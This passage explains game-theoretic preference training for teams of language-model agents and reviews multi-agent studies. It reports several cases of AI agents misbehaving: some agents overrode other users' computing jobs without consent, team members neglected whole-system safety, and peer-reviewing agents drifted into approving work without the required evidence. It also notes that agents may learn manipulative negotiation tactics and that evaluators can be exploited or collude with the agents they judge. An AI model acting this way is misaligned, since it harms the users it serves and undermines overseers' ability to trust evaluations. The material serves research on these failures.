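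For exact updates, Zhou and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ with each update. Random errors in the preferences add a fixed amount to the bound but don't slow this shrinkage. The largest permitted step size $\eta$ gets smaller as the number of possible answers grows. With $\beta=0.1$ and the largest permitted step, halving the bound takes about 49 updates for three answers and 14,000 for 1,000 answers. A language model has far more possible answers, so the theorem doesn't predict how quickly it will learn in practice.

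The researchers tested EGPO on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, using another trained model as the judge. Answers from the EGPO-trained model beat the starting model's in 77.4% of comparisons, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, the Munos team's algorithm. EGPO won between 53% and 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. Another method, MPO, did worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons, so cyclic preferences can also affect how researchers rank methods.

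### More opponents and more exploration

A policy that trains against one opponent may learn too much about that opponent. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, use several. In the idealised version, the new policy is

$$\pi_i^{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\ne i}\pi_j^t(y)\Big)^{\frac1{n-1}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(y\succ\pi_j^t)\Big)$$

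The first factor keeps the policy close to the average behaviour of its opponents, and the second favours answers that beat theirs. In practice, the opponents are past versions of the same model. The guarantee applies to the average policy and holds only if all players share evaluators.

Gemma 2 9B, trained using the method with preferences from a reward model, scored 57.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The best competing method, INPO, scored 56.1%. On another test, Arena-Hard, the scores were 52.3% and 48.0%. The paper gives no margins of error for these results, so the 1.2-point difference on AlpacaEval 2 could be chance.

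Wu and colleagues also tried giving each player a different reward model, which more closely resembles a team whose members have different evaluators. Results were often good, with up to 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2, but the proof no longer applies because one player's gain need not be another's loss. Even players with shared preferences may end up with different policies. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) proves that one multiplayer version has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy, but notes that there may be others in which they don't.

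An average win rate can also hide serious failures. An answer that wins half its comparisons against every rival has the same 50% average as one that wins 95% against half of them and 5% against the rest. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) give bad outcomes extra weight. They prove that one learner can still play both sides, and that the two-step update converges if the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong enough.

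All these methods need comparisons that reveal better answers. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO, which compares answers from its current policy, can fail to find such comparisons. In their worst case with $\beta=0.01$, INPO has at least a 90% chance of still being substantially far from the equilibrium after 1.8 billion samples, because its policy almost never produces the informative answers.

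Their algorithm, ENPO, trains a second policy to find answers on which the current policy could still be wrong. This serves a similar purpose to collecting comparisons of unilateral departures in a team. ENPO avoids the exponential growth in the number of samples, but the theoretical version still needs many queries because its batches grow with the cube of the round number, reaching on the order of a million queries by round 100.

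The researchers tested a version that needs less computation but lacks the guarantee on Llama 3 8B. Over three training runs, its best setting averaged 58.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 53.7% for INPO's best. At INPO's best step size, the new method scored slightly lower, at 52.0%. It did better than INPO with larger steps, where INPO fell below the untrained model.

Independent work supports the practical value of preference games, but not the theory behind them. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an earlier method called Direct Nash Optimization. Three rounds of training raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o also supplied the training preferences and judged the test, so the model may partly have learned to match GPT-4o's preferences. When a larger Llama model supplied the training preferences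 instead, 62% of the gain remained.

### A copy of the learner is not a teammate

The opponent in a preference game only supplies answers for comparison, so it doesn't block a corridor, drop a parcel or otherwise change what happens after the first policy acts. It is also usually a present or past copy of the learner, so its behavior is known. A robot from another company can change what happens after the learner acts, and because it has its own goals and learning method, its behavior isn't known in advance.

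An engineer who controls the whole team can avoid part of this problem by treating the team as one player. In the corridor, evaluators would compare complete joint behaviours, and in most comparisons they prefer both robots keeping right to any alternative. Always keeping right is therefore the equilibrium of the preference game without a penalty, and the team has no reason to settle on the worse convention. But large teams have too many joint behaviours to compare, and the engineer again has to divide credit among the team's members.

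The convergence proofs also assume that people's preferences stay fixed, and the methods that stop cycling can slow adaptation when preferences change. Suppose a policy cycles through A, B and C for 300 rounds, and evaluators then start to prefer A to both B and C. Even if the policy gives A in each of the next 300 rounds, its average over all 600 rounds gives A only two-thirds of the time. Giving older policies less weight in the average would shorten this delay, but averaging over too few rounds would bring the cycling back.

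## Feedback training for teams of language-model agents

Preference labels for a language model usually record which of two answers is better for one user talking to one model. After release, the model may work on a task with other agents, and those agents can change without further training. A company can replace the model behind an agent, edit its instructions or let it keep notes from earlier conversations. Each step alters the agent's policy, just as learning changed robot 2's policy in the corridor.

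Suppose several friends each have an assistant, and the assistants fill a shared dinner order with a spending limit. One assistant checks out as soon as its own user's dish is in the cart. This is helpful when there is only one user, but in the group the assistant may place the order before it reads a message that another diner wants only a side dish.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) observed this in simulated orders and bookings in *Worse Together*. In 94% to 99% of the cases that teams completed, the agent that checked out worked for the other user or had been sent that user's request. But the request was in that agent's context, the text it could use when it acted, in only 47% to 67% of cases. The final order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the request was in the context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not.

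Labels from single users can mislead here. Suppose immediate checkout is worth 1 if no message is waiting and -2 if one is, while reading messages first is always worth 0.8, slightly less than 1 because it takes longer. With one user, no message is ever waiting, so under the Bradley–Terry model evaluators prefer immediate checkout 55% of the time. If a message is waiting in 40% of group orders, immediate checkout is worth -0.2 on average, and evaluators who know how often messages are waiting prefer it only 27% of the time. More single-user labels would reduce the reward model's uncertainty about a ranking that is wrong for groups.

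### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

Most tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits what its developers and users intend, also involve one agent and one user. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on the same tasks. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which could not message one another. All nine agents ran on the same Claude model.

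The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27 cases, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The budget allowed only 14 treatments, so no program could meet both goals.

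In a second task with a similar conflict, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles, with one goal of limiting misinformation and another of attracting views. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' safety scores fell below those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
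|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | -59 | -3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | -36 | -17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -35 | -12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | -1 | -14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | -5 | -15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a team's good result on one task is weak evidence about how that team will do on another. A program that treated everybody would catch every case, so a higher safety score is not always better. The researchers use the single agent's compromise as the standard, so the gaps measure how far the teams moved from it towards saving money or gaining views.

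To find out why single agents caught more sepsis cases than teams, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check the transcripts for whether any agent ran the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the gap was 24 percentage points. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The researchers attribute the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each coder keeps to its own part and leaves problems with the whole program to others.

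The explanation fits the news task less well, because the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap there. Even for sepsis it is not proven, because the researchers assigned the team designs but only observed the behaviours.

The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the system's safety and allowed to change anyone's code. Together, these changes raised the sepsis detection rate by 32 percentage points over the unmodified team's. Adding only the safety lead raised it by 26 points but had almost no effect on the news task. Peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either.

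This suggests that feedback training needs more than labels on each agent's own work. An evaluator could correctly approve all eight parts of the sepsis program without learning that nobody had tested the whole program. Some labels have to cover the finished system, and some should reward an agent for checking work outside its own part when that is its job.

### A separate agent for each user

The coders in the sepsis task had a common goal, whereas Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different users and draw on the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five models in each: two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. In each scenario, they compared one coordinator serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other.

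| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline: value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

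In the fourth setting, the shared orders and bookings, coordinators honoured the special request about twice as often as teams did.

The causes varied. With the computing budget, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, agents often offered an urgent patient an alternative or a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams at the clinic succeeded less often with direct messages (70% of cases) than without them (81%), though agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes.

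The coordinator has an advantage partly because it receives every user's request, while a team has to pass the information around. But in 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

In one study, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. An evaluator who labeled runs only by the group's total output would therefore tend to reward agents for overriding other people's work.

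Each setting needed its own remedy. For orders and bookings, the researchers reran the teams' failed cases but blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 62% and 30%. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking and acting on information raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator.

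Both studies found that behaviour people would accept from a lone agent can produce worse results in a group. Neither study trained its agents or let them carry lessons from one run to the next, so the failures arose without any partner learning.

### Choosing a strategy while the partner adapts

A language-model agent can adapt during a conversation if something changes its instructions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ALSO*, do this with 12 written strategies, such as offering a small concession, listening for unspoken concerns or copying the other side's last move. Two agents with different private goals talk for up to 20 turns. In the main experiments both use the method, so each faces a partner that is also adapting. On every turn, the method works as follows:

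1. A small neural network reads the conversation so far and predicts how well each strategy would score.
2. The system picks a strategy at random, favouring those with high running scores, and adds it to the agent's instructions.
3. The agent speaks, and its partner replies.
4. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores the turn, and the small network trains on the result.
5. The system updates every strategy's running score with the prediction from step 1.

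The evaluator in step 4 scores seven things: believability, the relationship between the speakers, knowledge gained, secrets kept, respect for social rules, material benefit and progress towards the agent's goal. The system rescales these scores and averages them. After the conversation ends, GPT-4o scores the whole conversation on the same scales, and the reported results come from those final scores. No people give scores at any stage.

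The choice in step 2 follows the approach of an adversarial bandit. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, like the slot machines described earlier. In the adversarial version, the payoffs may change in any way over time. The rules for choosing and updating are

$$\pi_k^{(t)}\propto e^{\eta S_k^{(t-1)}},\qquad S_k^{(t)}=\lambda S_k^{(t-1)}+\hat v_k^{(t)}$$

where $\pi_k^{(t)}$ is the probability of choosing strategy $k$ on turn $t$, $\hat v_k^{(t)}$ is its predicted score and $S_k^{(t)}$ is its running score. The researchers set $\eta=10$ and $\lambda=0.9$, so each turn counts for 10% less with every turn that follows.

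Suppose the network predicts a value 0.05 higher for conceding than for bargaining hard. After one turn, conceding is 1.6 times as likely as bargaining hard, and after ten turns it is 26 times as likely. If the partner then changes so that bargaining hard is better by 0.05, and the network's predictions reflect this immediately, bargaining hard becomes the more likely choice after five turns. With $\lambda=1$, the two would take ten turns to become equally likely.

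A standard adversarial bandit learns only from the rewards of options it has tried. ALSO uses the network's predictions to update all 12 strategies every turn, which makes better use of a short conversation. Because it relies on these predictions, the usual guarantees no longer apply, and the researchers claim none.

On 14 difficult scenarios, the average score across the seven dimensions rose from 3.02 without strategies to 3.53 with ALSO. The best competing method scored 3.43. The score for the relationship between the speakers rose most, from 1.32 to 2.43 on a scale from -5 to 5. On the full set of 90 scenarios, the average was 3.62 without strategies, 3.89 with ALSO and 3.85 with the best competing method.

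In a smaller test of 14 conversations, one per scenario, removing the discount on older turns lowered the overall score from 3.91 to 3.57. This supports favouring recent evidence, although the sample is small. Replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen-2.5-72B as the judge of individual turns lowered the final score about as much, to 3.59.

Li and colleagues also show that the reward for a fixed strategy drifts over the course of a conversation, which they attribute to partners adapting. But the reward could drift even with a partner that never adapts, because the conversation moves from greetings to bargaining. A comparison with a frozen partner would help separate the two explanations.

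The scores also may not match what people want. One strategy is to imply that the agent's offer won't last, and another is to play down its interest in things it values. If the evaluator gives these tactics high scores, the method will use them more, even if a person on the other side would object.

### Training the evaluator alongside the agents

ALSO's evaluators never change, so they may have to judge tactics unlike anything in their training. One response is to keep training the evaluator while the agents improve. This differs from the preference games described earlier, where the players improved but the source of preferences stayed fixed.

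Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for different jobs. A conversation agent answers the user. A feedback agent then labels the answer as unsafe, as an unnecessary refusal, or as neither, and if it finds a fault it suggests a revision. A separate language model, whose judgements serve as the reference, gives an answer 1 if it is safe and not an unnecessary refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback agent's reward is

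$$R_{\text{feedback}}=\big[R(\text{revised answer})-R(\text{first answer})\big]\times \mathbb 1[\text{labels correct}]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent's labels match the separate judge's and 0 if they don't. Advice that turns a bad answer into a good one earns 1, and advice that spoils a good answer earns -1. Advice that the conversation agent already follows without being told earns nothing, so the reward keeps pace with the partner.

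In the first stage of training, the feedback agent learns to label answers while the conversation agent's weights stay frozen. In the second stage, both agents learn together. The table gives averages over several test sets.

| Method | Attacks that produced unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
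| Feedback agent trained with a frozen partner | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| Both trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Training both agents gave the best results, but the comparison with a frozen partner doesn't isolate the value of learning together, because the frozen conversation agent received no training. Training the two agents in turn would be a fairer test.

When the researchers removed the condition that labels must be correct, the feedback agent still learned to give helpful advice, but its labels became less accurate. Even with the condition, the fully trained agent correctly labelled 60.6% of answers to borderline harmless requests, down from 63.9% before training, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the answers had also changed.

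Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator change only at set times. Their system improves agents by rewriting the code around a language model, not the model itself:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for a period and grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system creates new evaluators and tests them on held-out examples with known human or objective grades.
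3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it has done better on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and regrades earlier agents when it needs them.

Within each period the agents have a fixed target, much like a robot whose partner has temporarily stopped learning. The last step serves the same purpose as rescoring stored experience after a reward model changes. If the system uses the held-out examples to estimate each evaluator's accuracy to within 3 percentage points, a replacement can lower the true accuracy by at most 6 points.

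On a coding benchmark, agents that evolved with a code reviewer passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for agents from a search without a reviewer. Tests could check the code directly, so this gain doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion. Scientific papers have no such test, so a panel of four AI reviewers judged them. The panel accepted 38.8% of the new system's papers, compared with 21.8% for the older search at about the same cost. One of the four reviewers came from the new system, but the other three also accepted more of its papers, averaging 42% compared with 26% for the older search.

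The results for mathematical proofs were less convincing. The best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a fixed, human-designed system. Without the grader that evolved alongside the agent, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, so the lead depended on that grader. Both differences are small compared with the margins of error.

### Keeping the evaluator tied to people

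An evaluator that learns alongside the agents can judge behaviour that older labels never covered. But the agents and the evaluator can also come to agree with each other while both move away from what people want. Their training scores would not reveal this, because both scores partly measure how well the two agree. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a related drift without any training. Agents that checked each other's work gradually began to approve it without the evidence their rules required.

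*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* describes an evaluator's bias and an attempt to correct it. A reviewer from the older search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore rewarded each new reviewer for rejecting AI-written papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and matched 80% of the known decisions on human papers. Similar rates don't prove that its decisions were right, because the reward treats each of those earlier acceptances as a mistake and no people read the papers to check.

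Some systems have no outside reference for their rewards. In *CoMAS* (2025), several language-model agents propose solutions and evaluate one another's, and a language-model judge turns the discussion into rewards. The trained agents consistently outperformed untrained ones on several benchmarks, so this kind of feedback can improve skills, but benchmark scores don't measure whether people would approve of how the agents behave.

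Zong and colleagues warn that higher scores in such systems can hide agents that exploit the evaluator, work well only with their training partners or lose variety. They recommend testing with evaluators that took no part in training and with earlier versions of the partners. An independent model can still share the trained evaluator's biases, so people should do some of the checks.

Checking an evaluator against human judgments takes far fewer labels than training does. Suppose an evaluator agrees with people on 80% of comparisons at first. With 100 new human labels, chance alone typically moves the measured agreement by about 4 points, so a fall to 65% would stand out, but a fall to 75% could easily be missed. The comparisons need to show the current team's behaviour, because an evaluator can stay accurate on old examples while misjudging what the agents have learned since.
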